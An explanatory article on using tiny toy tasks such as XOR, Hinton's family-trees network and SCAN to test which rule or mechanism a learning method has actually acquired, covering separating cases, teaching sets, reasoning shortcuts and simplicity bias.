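# Minimum viable datasets: using tiny tasks to test whether a learning method understands what it has learned

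## What a minimum viable dataset is and what it tests

A minimum viable dataset is the smallest set of examples, all following a known rule, that someone can use to check a claim about a learning method. The claim may be that a neural network has learned the rule rather than a coincidence in its examples, that a language model reasons, or that a tool for inspecting networks correctly describes what they compute. The name is modelled on the "minimum viable product" of software companies and is not an established technical term. Researchers more often speak of toy tasks, which are artificial learning problems simple enough that the experimenter knows the correct rule and every factor that bears on it.

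Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the examples, but many different rules may match the same examples. Minimum viable datasets use problems small enough that anyone can list those rules, which nobody can do for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

A task with two binary inputs and one binary output is enough to show this. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on three of the four possible input combinations and leaves out the fourth.

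| Input | In training? | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | no | 1 | 0 |

The intended rule is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one digit of the input is 1. But OR, which gives 1 when at least one digit is 1, fits the three training examples equally well, so it is a *rival rule*. The input 11 is the only *separating case*, an input on which the intended rule and a rival give different answers. It is also a *held-out case* because the experimenter uses it only for testing. Not every held-out case is a separating case. If the experimenter adds ten irrelevant binary digits to the end of every input, 3,072 different strings begin with 00, 01 or 10. A network could train on half of these strings and score 100% on the other half, whichever rule it had learned.

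The three examples fit OR as well as XOR, so a network that answers 1 on 11 has followed OR without making a logical mistake. Which rule it learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. Here the bias may well favour OR, since a single threshold neuron can compute OR but not XOR. If the network learns OR because it is easier to learn or more strongly signalled in the data, OR is a *shortcut*. If the experimenter added the fourth row to the training set, only XOR would fit, but no input would remain to test whether the network had learned a rule or stored four answers.

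### Three meanings of "understands the task"

Someone who says a system understands a task may mean that it answers the separating cases correctly, that its *mechanism* (the steps inside the trained network that produce its answers) matches the structure of the task, or that it can state the rule and then apply it. A system can meet one of these criteria without the others more easily than experience with people would suggest.

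Examiners judge understanding by right answers to a few well-chosen questions, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) works out when that is reasonable. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f\**. A "keystone" set *S* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation a human could hold that agrees with *f\** on everything in *S* must be *f\** itself. Exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

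The power of a test depends on which mistakes the test-taker can make. If OR and XOR are the only candidates, the keystone set for XOR contains one input, 11. If the candidates are all sixteen functions from two bits to one, it contains all four inputs. For language models the list of candidates is unknown, and a confused model may pass an exam that no confused human could. A toy task avoids this problem because it is small enough that the experimenter doesn't have to guess the candidates.

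Mancoridis and colleagues also measured the gap between stating a rule and applying it. They asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example on request and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They misclassified examples a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are no guide to current ones. The labels are also less certain than those in a toy task, since some rest on experts' readings of Reddit posts. Despite these limitations, the results show that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use, at least for systems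 trained on a great many definitions.

Deciding whether a network's mechanism matches its task requires a standard for what counts as a match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses one, using a task called hierarchical equality: given two pairs of objects, decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm labels each pair "same" or "different", then compares the labels. On this view, a network implements that algorithm if something in its internal activity corresponds to each label, and changing that activity changes the output as changing the label would in the algorithm. Training tends to spread information over many overlapping units, so each label is unlikely to have its own neuron, and the analyst has to translate the network's activity into new coordinates before looking for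 the labels.

### Why right answers may not settle the mechanism

The classic argument that behaviour cannot show what produced it comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever one is asked. Block imagines the vast but finite set of all strings of sentences that people could type to one another in an hour. A large team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way for the hour. The machine's replies are as good as the programmers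 could make them, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

The natural objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block himself estimates that it would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes his conclusion and maintains that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

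A lookup table that could hold a conversation would be so large that it exists only as a philosopher's thought experiment. For a toy task, a lookup table is small enough to be realistic, and it can get every answer right. XOR needs only four rows. Even a small network might build such a table. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the naive way to do this, with one neuron dedicated to detecting each memorised sequence, but also points out how inefficient this would be.

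Testing on held-out cases addresses part of this worry. Block's machine has an entry for every input because its programmers thought of every conversation in advance. A network that had only stored its three training examples would have no entry for 11, so a correct answer there is evidence that it did more than store them, though it doesn't show which mechanism produced the answer.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides what amounts to a working example of Block's point. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running one over every pixel produces a picture that completely records its behaviour on every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and drew a skull. The researchers trained another to draw the same skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard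 method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error. The outputs matched, but each hidden neuron's activity can also be seen as a picture, and those pictures looked radically different. The evolved network kept separate features of the image in separate, reusable parts, while the trained one spread them across redundant parts that interfered with one another. When the researchers varied individual weights, the trained network was much worse at changing one feature while leaving the rest intact.

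Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same internal disorder. A few small pictures are weak evidence for that, but one example is enough to show that networks can agree on every output and still use different mechanisms. The example also gives a practical reason to care about mechanism, whatever one thinks of Block's argument, because two networks that agree on every listed input may behave differently once somebody modifies them or trains them further.

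### What makes a dataset viable

A minimum viable dataset first needs a rule that the experimenter knows and can use to mark answers. Simple material alone is not enough. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) provides simple machine-written stories for training very small language models, following an earlier collection called TinyStories. Such stories are useful for studying how small models work, but a story has many acceptable next sentences, so there is no answer key. *TinySQL* (2025) comes closer because its task is to turn requests such as "Show me all employee salaries" into database queries, and each request has one right answer.

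The symbols should also be few and have simple meanings, which is harder to arrange for language models than it looks. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) poses 500 kinship problems, each in two versions. In one pair, the plain version states that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other version first defines "nuk" as *is a parent of* and "wug" as *are siblings*, then gives the same facts in those words. The answer to both is "aunt". According to the paper's subtitle, kinship reasoning in language models is "not indifferent to presentation". The comparison is imperfect because the definitions make the second version longer and the facts may come in a different order. Still, the word "parent" draws on everything a model has already learned about parents, so an experiment that uses it may be testing that knowledge instead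 of the rule.

The experimenter should also be able to list all the inputs, as with XOR, or generate new ones at will, as with sums. Otherwise the experimenter can't find the separating cases, which are the last requirement, or be sure that none of them were in the training data.

With a minimum viable dataset, the experimenter can usually have as many examples as they like, but limits them so that the result can be interpreted. This differs from learning from little data, where examples are scarce and the aim is to do well anyway. How small the dataset can be depends on the claim being tested. A claim about what happens late in a long training run may need thousands of examples before there is anything to check. A minimum viable dataset also differs from a benchmark for ranking products, which stops being useful once every leading model scores near 100%. XOR was never useful for ranking,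 but it remains useful when every model can solve it, because researchers use it to study which rule or mechanism produced the answers.

### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Geoffrey Hinton, 1986) describes an early example, the family-trees task. It has 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees have the same shape. Twelve relations connect them: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relation, such as Colin and *has-aunt*, and has to produce everyone who fits. The two trees yield 104 such questions that have answers. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 passes and held out the other four.

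Each person has a separate input unit, so to begin with Colin is no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to anyone in the Italian family. But the 24 person units feed into only six units in the next layer, so the network has to represent each person as a pattern of activity over those six. After training, Hinton found from the weights that some of the six had come to encode properties that the examples never state. One mainly distinguished English from Italian. Most of the others didn't depend on nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could help it with the other. Another unit encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity, and another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

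None of the six units that encode people represented their sex, because the questions didn't require it. "Aunt" already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person asked about adds nothing. One of the six units that encode relations did specialise in the sex of the answer. Hinton remarks that including *spouse* in the list of relations would have created more pressure to encode sex for people too. This matters when designing such a task, because the distinctions a network encodes depend on which ones the chosen questions need.

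Hinton ran the whole procedure twice from different random starting weights. One run got all four held-out questions right and the other got three. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are unreliable on small test sets. The standard error of a proportion *p* on *N* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is zero for four out of four, even though four questions leave a lot of uncertainty. They recommend, among other methods, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and updating on the results. With *S* successes, that gives a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 48% to over 99% for four out of four, and from about 28% to 95% for three out of four. The two runs shouldn't be pooled into seven out of eight, because both used the same four questions.

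The test is therefore almost worthless as a measurement of accuracy, but it is much better at ruling out rival explanations for correct answers. A network that picked one of the 24 people at random would get all four right about once in 330,000 attempts. Hinton also shows that a method relying on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would do badly. The four questions are separating cases for this method because the person in each had appeared with other answers during training but never with the correct one, so the correlations favor a wrong answer.

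They may not be for others. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026), which extends the dataset, objects that a network could do well on it just by learning which relations are inverses of each other. If training includes the fact that James has a son Colin, a network can find Colin's father by running that fact backwards, with no need to combine relations. The extended version therefore adds a symmetric *sibling* relation and relations built up in steps, such as mother's sister, and draws most of its held-out questions from these additions. (It counts 112 facts in the original where Hinton counts 104, because eight of his questions have two answers.)

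Hinton's network has some claim to understanding in the sense of giving right answers. It has a better claim than most to understanding in the sense of having a mechanism that fits the task, although the evidence comes from reading its weights, not intervening on them. It cannot meet the third sense, stating the rule, because it only outputs people. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether a network really understands what *old* means, Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active. He was bolder in his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, where he presented the network as a tiny language model, today's large models as its descendants, and their understanding of language as much like our own. The small network does show that learning to predict the missing word can produce meaningful features, but results from 104 family facts cannot establish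 whether large models work the same way.

### Simple data and simple networks

Hinton's experiment used a small dataset and a small network, but either can be small without the other. In a February 2026 blog post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu distinguishes four combinations, according to whether the data and the network are each simple or complex. He counts all of them as toy models except complex data with a complex network. He notes that physicists can simplify only the model, because the phenomena are fixed, whereas AI researchers control both the data and the network.

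| Data | Network | Liu's example | Where the kinds of evidence fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | Much of the mathematical theory of learning | Theory; small networks taken apart; many behavioural experiments and tests with planted answers |
| Simple | Complex | Controlled tasks given to real language models | Puzzles for reasoning models; the remaining behavioural experiments |
| Complex | Simple | Fitting a network with a built-in symmetry, to see whether the data share it | None, since the rule is not known beforehand |
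| Complex | Complex | Mainstream AI | The far end of studies of transfer |

A minimum viable dataset belongs in the first two rows by definition. To address the complaint that toy results may not hold elsewhere, or may hold for different reasons, Liu proposes moving towards the realistic case one change at a time.

His second row combines two situations that provide quite different evidence. In the first, a researcher trains a large network from scratch on a toy task, and so knows exactly what was in its training data. In the second, a researcher gives the same task to a commercial model already trained on much of the internet. The rule is just as simple and the answers are just as easy to mark, but nobody outside the company can say with confidence which cases were held out.

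## How many examples it takes to rule out the wrong rules

A yes-or-no rule on *n* binary inputs can be written as a table with 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows, each containing a 0 or a 1. Seeing *m* different rows fixes those entries, so 2<sup>(2<sup>*n*</sup> − *m*)</sup> rules still fit. With two inputs and three rows seen, 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 rules remain, which were OR and XOR in the earlier example. With seven inputs, the table has 128 rows, and a learner that has seen half of them still has 2<sup>64</sup> rules to choose from, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

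On any unseen row, half of the rules that fit the examples give a 0 and half give a 1, because each rule has a counterpart that differs from it only on that row. A learner that picked at random among these rules would therefore average 50% on held-out rows, even if it had seen 127 of the 128. When a network does better than that, the examples alone cannot be the reason. Either the experimenter restricted the rules it could learn, or its inductive bias favored some of them over others.

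### Teaching sets

An experimenter who wants the examples alone to identify the intended rule has to limit the list of rival rules, and few experimenters care about every conceivable rival anyway. Suppose the inputs are strings of twelve binary digits and the intended rule is XOR of the first two, so the other ten are irrelevant. Ruling out every other conceivable rule would take all 4,096 possible inputs, leaving none for testing.

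In 1995 the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns published a measure of how many examples it takes to rule out a given list of rival rules. Two other groups had the same idea independently, according to *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015). A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other rule in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the rule is the size of its smallest teaching set. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives the teaching dimension of a whole class as the largest among its rules: TD(*H*) = max TD(*h*) over the rules *h* in *H*. The "keystone" set of Mancoridis and colleagues is also a teaching set, for the class of interpretations that a human could hold.

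For the twelve-digit strings, the number of examples depends almost entirely on the class:

| Candidate rules | Intended rule | Examples needed | A smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR or XOR of the first two digits | XOR | 1 | Any string that begins with 11 |
| OR of any group of digits | OR of the first two | 3 | The string whose only 1 comes first; the string whose only 1 comes second; 00 followed by ten 1s |
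| XOR of any group of digits (1 if the group holds an odd number of 1s) | XOR of the first two | 12 | The twelve strings that contain a single 1 |
| Every rule | Any | 4,096 | The whole table |

A task with more possible inputs doesn't always need more examples. If the rule is a cut-off on a ruler, with 0 below it and 1 above, the last point below the cut-off and the first point above it are enough to identify the rule, however many points the ruler has. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) uses this as its introductory case. With infinitely many inputs, there may be no finite set of examples that identifies the rule, and *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no general procedure can decide whether a class of rules has a finite teaching dimension. A toy task with a finite list of inputs avoids this problem.

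The theory assumes a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* describes this as a limitation, because modern methods select a single rule by minimising error, usually with a penalty that favours some solutions. A network may therefore need fewer examples than the teaching dimension, because its bias can favour the right rule before the examples have ruled out the others. It may also learn a wrong rule from a complete teaching set, because it can learn rules outside the class the experimenter defined.

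### When the logic is known but the symbols are not

Neuro-symbolic systems divide a task in two. A neural network recognises concepts in raw input, such as the digits in a picture, and a fixed piece of logic computes the answer from them. Researchers usually train these systems on the final answers only, since labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys a failure called the *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system answers correctly but has recognised the wrong concepts.

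XOR is the simplest case. If the recogniser reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets every answer right, because XOR depends only on whether the two digits differ. Training on all four combinations can't rule out this error, because none of them gives a different answer when 0 and 1 are swapped.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato and colleagues worked out how to count such shortcuts. They assume that each picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Let *β* be the known logic and *α* a map from the true concepts to the recognised ones. A map fits if *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every combination of concepts *g* in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that fit, minus one for the correct map.

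A recogniser that reads both digits of an XOR picture at once can map 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10, and still give the right answers. That makes 2<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. In general, when all combinations occur in training, each group of *M* combinations with the same answer multiplies the count by *M<sup>M</sup>*. If the recogniser instead applies one map to each digit separately, there are only four possible maps. The two that read every digit alike fail because the answer would always be 0, which leaves the correct map and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

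The same ambiguity arises in more realistic tasks. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a recogniser that confuses the two never causes a wrong decision. The confusion matters once somebody reuses the recogniser with a different rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an autonomous ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, so it drives on when it mistakes pedestrians in the road for a red light.

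Sums distinguish digits better than XOR does, so a few well-chosen ones can fix the whole map. Suppose a recogniser sees pictures of the digits 0 to 3 and gives each digit some value from 0 to 3, always the same value for the same digit. Training supplies only the sums of pairs. The number of maps that fit depends on which sums the experimenter picks, and on whether two digits may share a value:

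| Facts in training | Maps that fit | Maps that fit if no two digits share a value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 24 |
| 0+3=3, 1+2=3 | 16 | 8 |
| 0+1=1, 0+2=2 | 8 | 1 |
| 0+1=1, 2+3=5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0+1=1, 0+2=2, 2+3=5 | 1 | 1 |

The fact 0+1=1 shows that the digits 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1, but not which digit has which value. Likewise, 2+3=5 shows that the digits 2 and 3 have the values 2 and 3 in some order, so the two facts together leave 2 × 2 = 4 possible maps from digits to values. Adding 0+2=2 leaves only the correct map. If the digit 0 had the value 1, the digit 2 would also need the value 1, but 2+3=5 limits it to 2 or 3.

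Two facts are never enough if digits may share values. Two facts have only four addends, and a digit that appears in neither fact could take any value, so each of the four digits must appear exactly once. Each fact then pairs two different digits, and swapping their values leaves the sum unchanged. If the experimenter already knows that no two digits share a value, 0+1=1 and 0+2=2 are enough.

The choice of third fact also matters. A recogniser that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 reads 0+3 as 1+2 and still answers 3. Adding 0+3=3 as the third fact would therefore have left two maps instead of one, and a recogniser that had misread all four digits would pass if 0+3 were the held-out case.

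It is easy to misjudge by eye whether a set of examples rules out every wrong rule. In one example, Marconato and colleagues propose training on the products 20 and 6 as well as the sums 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. They state that only the correct map gets both the sums and the products right. But addition and multiplication both ignore order, so swapping 4 with 5 still gives 9 and 20. Also asking whether the first digit is the larger one would remove the ambiguity. Their other remedy, which adds 5+5=10 and 5+3=8 to the original sums, does work.

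A program can do this checking. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) write the facts as logical constraints, exclude the intended map and have a solver look for another one-to-one map that satisfies the constraints. Checking only swaps of two values would miss some shortcuts. In their counterexample, the constraints require the values of three symbols to follow the cycle 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but moving every value one step forward breaks none.

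Confirming that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance, but the solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. Only two of the eight had no shortcuts, even when no two concepts could share a value. However, for the four tasks that didn't involve handwritten digits, Takemura and colleagues used a few synthetic examples instead of the full training data, and the full data could rule out more maps.

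*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) comes with a tool called countrss that estimates how many shortcuts a task has before anyone trains a network on it. When the count isn't zero, the most direct remedy is to label some concepts. Telling the system which pictures show 0 and which show 1 rules out all but the correct one of the eight one-to-one maps that fit 0+3=3 and 1+2=3.

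When even a few labels are too expensive, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, suggest leaving the shortcuts in place and making the system less confident about the concepts they affect. Their method trains several recognisers to give correct answers while differing as much as possible in the concepts they use, then averages them. One recogniser may label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians, so the average is uncertain about both. All of them have to recognise green lights correctly, so the average stays confident about green lights. The method made three existing architectures better at signalling unreliable concepts on four datasets. The recognisers can agree on a concept and still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

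### Why networks often find the intended rule anyway

A network's inductive bias doesn't help it choose among the four digit maps. Under ordinary random initialisation, the output units for the values 0 and 1 are interchangeable before training, and so are those for 2 and 3. The facts 0+1=1 and 2+3=5 don't break either symmetry. Each map is therefore equally likely, and the network should learn the correct one in a quarter of the runs that fit the facts. Most rival rules are not symmetric in this way, so the bias can favour one over another.

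Even a single neuron with random weights produces some rules far more often than others. Suppose it outputs 1 when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is above zero, and the experimenter draws both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time, both weights are positive and the neuron computes OR. Another quarter of the time, both are negative and it outputs 0 for every input. Four other rules each appear an eighth of the time. OR therefore appears four times as often as it would if all sixteen rules were equally likely, and XOR never appears.

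In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights ten billion times for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. They recorded which of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) each draw computed. Some rules, mostly simple ones, came up many times. If all rules were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by writing out its 128 outputs in a row and estimating how far a standard compression method could shorten them. The upper limit on a rule's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Networks trained on some of the 128 possible inputs also predicted the outputs for the rest much better when the target rule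 was simple.

That experiment shows a bias and good generalisation occurring together. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias explains the generalisation by changing the bias while keeping the data the same. They weakened their networks' bias towards simple rules by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. These networks could still fit the training rows, but they did worse on held-out rows when the target was simple.

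They also explain why the strength of the bias matters. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules, so the complex rules together outweigh the simple ones unless each rule's probability about halves with each bit. The bias they measured was close to that strength. By combining it with how well rules of each complexity tend to fit the data, they could predict fairly accurately which rules the trained networks would learn.

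This kind of sampling is feasible with seven inputs, but nobody can repeat it in the same way for a large model. Compressed length is also a rough measure of how readily a network produces a rule. It limits how often a rule can appear but doesn't guarantee any minimum, so a rule that is simple to describe can still be rare. XOR, for example, takes one line to state, but the single neuron never produces it. A bias towards simple rules also helps only when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, because if a shortcut is simpler, the bias leads the network to that instead.

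A network that is trained on 00, 01 and 10 and then answers 1 on 11 passes the test if the experimenter intended OR and fails if the experimenter intended XOR. The result depends only on whether the network's bias matches the intended rule. If the training examples had been a teaching set, ruling out every other rule the network could learn, they would explain a pass. When they leave other rules possible, the bias explains some or all of it.

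A pass of the second kind can still support the claim that the method's bias suits tasks like this one. It can't show that the examples were sufficient, and it gives little reason to expect the same result from a network with a different architecture or different initial weights. One way to test how much the result depends on the bias is to repeat the experiment with the bias deliberately altered, as Mingard and colleagues did.

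### Whether equal scores hide different computations

Training data can leave several solutions open. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely used, general-purpose AI systems, and that researchers need a mathematical account of how patterns in the data shape the structure inside a network.

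OR and XOR are enough to show that rules with equal training performance can differ on new inputs. Networks that give different answers must, almost by definition, compute something different. Kumar and colleagues showed with two skull-drawing networks that networks can also work differently inside while producing the same output.

For a toy task, someone who can list all the inputs can test the separating cases directly, so looking inside the network isn't the only remedy. The argument for looking inside is stronger for large models, where nobody can list either the inputs or the rival rules, and those are the systems Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have in mind. That is a reason to want something beyond tests, but it doesn't show that a theory of internal structure is attainable. They acknowledge the objection that such a theory may be intractable or unnecessary, and answer it partly by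 comparison with earlier dangerous technologies.

They also argue that a learner may favour the wrong rule even when the data do count against it. Here they rely on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain generalisation in models such as neural networks. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which each region of possible weights has a probability given the data. With *n* examples, the negative logarithm of a region's weight in that comparison is approximately

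*n*ℓ + *λ* log *n*,

where ℓ is the average error of the best solution in the region and *λ* measures its complexity. The region with the lower total is more probable. A simple solution *u* therefore beats a more accurate but more complex solution *v* as long as

*n*(ℓ<sub>*u*</sub> − ℓ<sub>*v*</sub>) < (*λ*<sub>*v*</sub> − *λ*<sub>*u*</sub>) log *n*.

For instance, if the simple solution's error is 0.01 higher and its complexity is 5 lower, it remains more probable until there are about 4,200 examples.

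If a dataset has no separating cases, both solutions fit it equally well, so the left side of the formula is zero and the odds in favour of the simpler one grow as *n* to the power *λ*<sub>*v*</sub> − *λ*<sub>*u*</sub>. More examples of the same kind then make the simpler rule even more likely, whether or not it is the intended one, so one separating case would help more than thousands of extra examples that fit both rules.

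The formula is an approximation for large *n*, so it is least reliable for very small datasets. It also describes Bayesian inference, whereas researchers train networks by gradient descent, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the two may favour different weights. Mingard and colleagues found that a Bayesian calculation predicted the behaviour of their trained networks well. This is some evidence that the two methods often favour the same weights, but it comes mainly from rules with seven inputs.

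## Experiments that train on a tiny task and test on withheld combinations

The most direct way to find out which rule a network has learned is to withhold some cases where the possible rules give different answers, train the network from scratch on the rest, and test it on the withheld cases. Experimenters may withhold a combination of familiar parts, every example above a certain length, or the examples that break a correlation found everywhere else in the data. A low score on these cases could just mean that the network never learned the task, so experimenters usually also test it on randomly withheld cases. They often compare the network with other kinds of network, and occasionally with people.

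### SCAN

The best-known task of this kind is SCAN, from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It tests a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that nothing about a neural network guarantees that if it can understand "John saw Mary", it can also understand "Mary saw John". A person who can understand one can also understand the other, and a system that builds sentences out of symbols would by default understand both or neither.

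In SCAN, a network reads a command in simplified English and must output the matching actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, "jump opposite left" means LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "jump around left" means LTURN JUMP four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a phrase. "And" joins two phrases, while "after" joins them and puts the second phrase's actions first.

The grammar is small enough that its commands can be counted by hand. Five verbs (walk, look, run, jump and turn) each take two directions in three ways, which makes 30 phrases. All except "turn" can also stand alone, bringing the total to 34. Each phrase can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102. A command is one of these 102 phrases, or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102<sup>2</sup> = 20,910 commands.

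Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for machine translation. They tried 180 designs on each test, with five random starts for each design. The table gives the average for whichever design did best. (The command counts in the last two rows follow from the grammar.)

| What the test withholds | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
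|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | about 16,700 | about 4,200 | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combination with other words | 19,702 | 1,208 | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 13,204 | 7,706 | 1.2% |

The first row shows that the networks could learn the task. One trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But the networks in the last row were trained on "run", "walk" and "look" in every combination and on "jump" only by itself, and they got almost every combined "jump" command wrong.

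"Turn left" is easier because its action, LTURN, appears in the answers to many training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears in training only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni saw the effect of this when they measured how similar one network's activity was for different commands, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The command most similar to "run" was "look", at 0.73. The command most similar to "jump" scored only 0.15.

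Even with 90% accuracy on "turn left", the network made some odd errors. In a typical run, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine a person doing if they understood either command.

To test whether the networks failed on long commands only because they stopped too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to continue until the answer had the correct number of actions. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got fewer than a quarter of the 48-action commands right.

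### People with 14 examples

Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that people would pass such a test. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested this with a version of SCAN that used nonsense words and coloured circles, so that knowing English would help little. Four of the words stand for colours. Of the other three, "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it ("wif blicket dax" is green, red, green), and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. Participants learned all this from 14 examples, which stayed on screen during the test. One colour word, "zup", appeared only alone in the examples, as "jump" does in SCAN.

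Participants who passed the attention checks got 84.3% of instructions with a single function right, and 76.0% of those that combined several. They got 72.5% right even when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Recurrent networks that trained on the same 14 examples, going through them about 700 times, never averaged more than 2.5%.

The comparison between people and networks isn't equal, because the participants were adults who had been learning new words all their lives and the networks started from random weights. A second experiment shows some of the assumptions people already had. Participants learned that "dax" means red and had to guess the meaning of "zup", with only red and blue circles available. Eighteen of the 22 answered with a single blue circle, although nothing they had seen ruled out red. People tend to assume that different words have different meanings, and to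 expect one symbol per word, in the same order as the words. Lake and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the errors in the first experiment to translating word by word. Despite these errors, the people who passed had an inductive bias that mostly suited the task.

### Networks that solve SCAN

If people pass because of what they learned beforehand, it makes sense to give a network comparable practice. Lake and Baroni (2023) did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own small artificial language. In each episode, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) received worked examples in the language, then a new instruction to translate. The meanings of the words changed between episodes, so the network had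 to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on new languages, including the one from the human study.

The best of ten runs got every instruction in the human task right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for people. Its mistakes also resembled human ones, which is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included wrong answers of the same kinds in its training, at about the rate at which people gave them.

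The network trained on versions of SCAN in which words swapped meanings. It then scored 99.78% on the "jump" test but zero on the length test. The same transformer with ordinary training scored 0.73% on the "jump" test.

The "jump" result shows that a standard network can learn to use a new word in combination, but not that networks do this without specific practice. The score of zero on the length test shows how narrow the benefit of that practice can be. Lake and Baroni accept a version of this limit, concluding that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instruction itself is unlike the examples within the episode.

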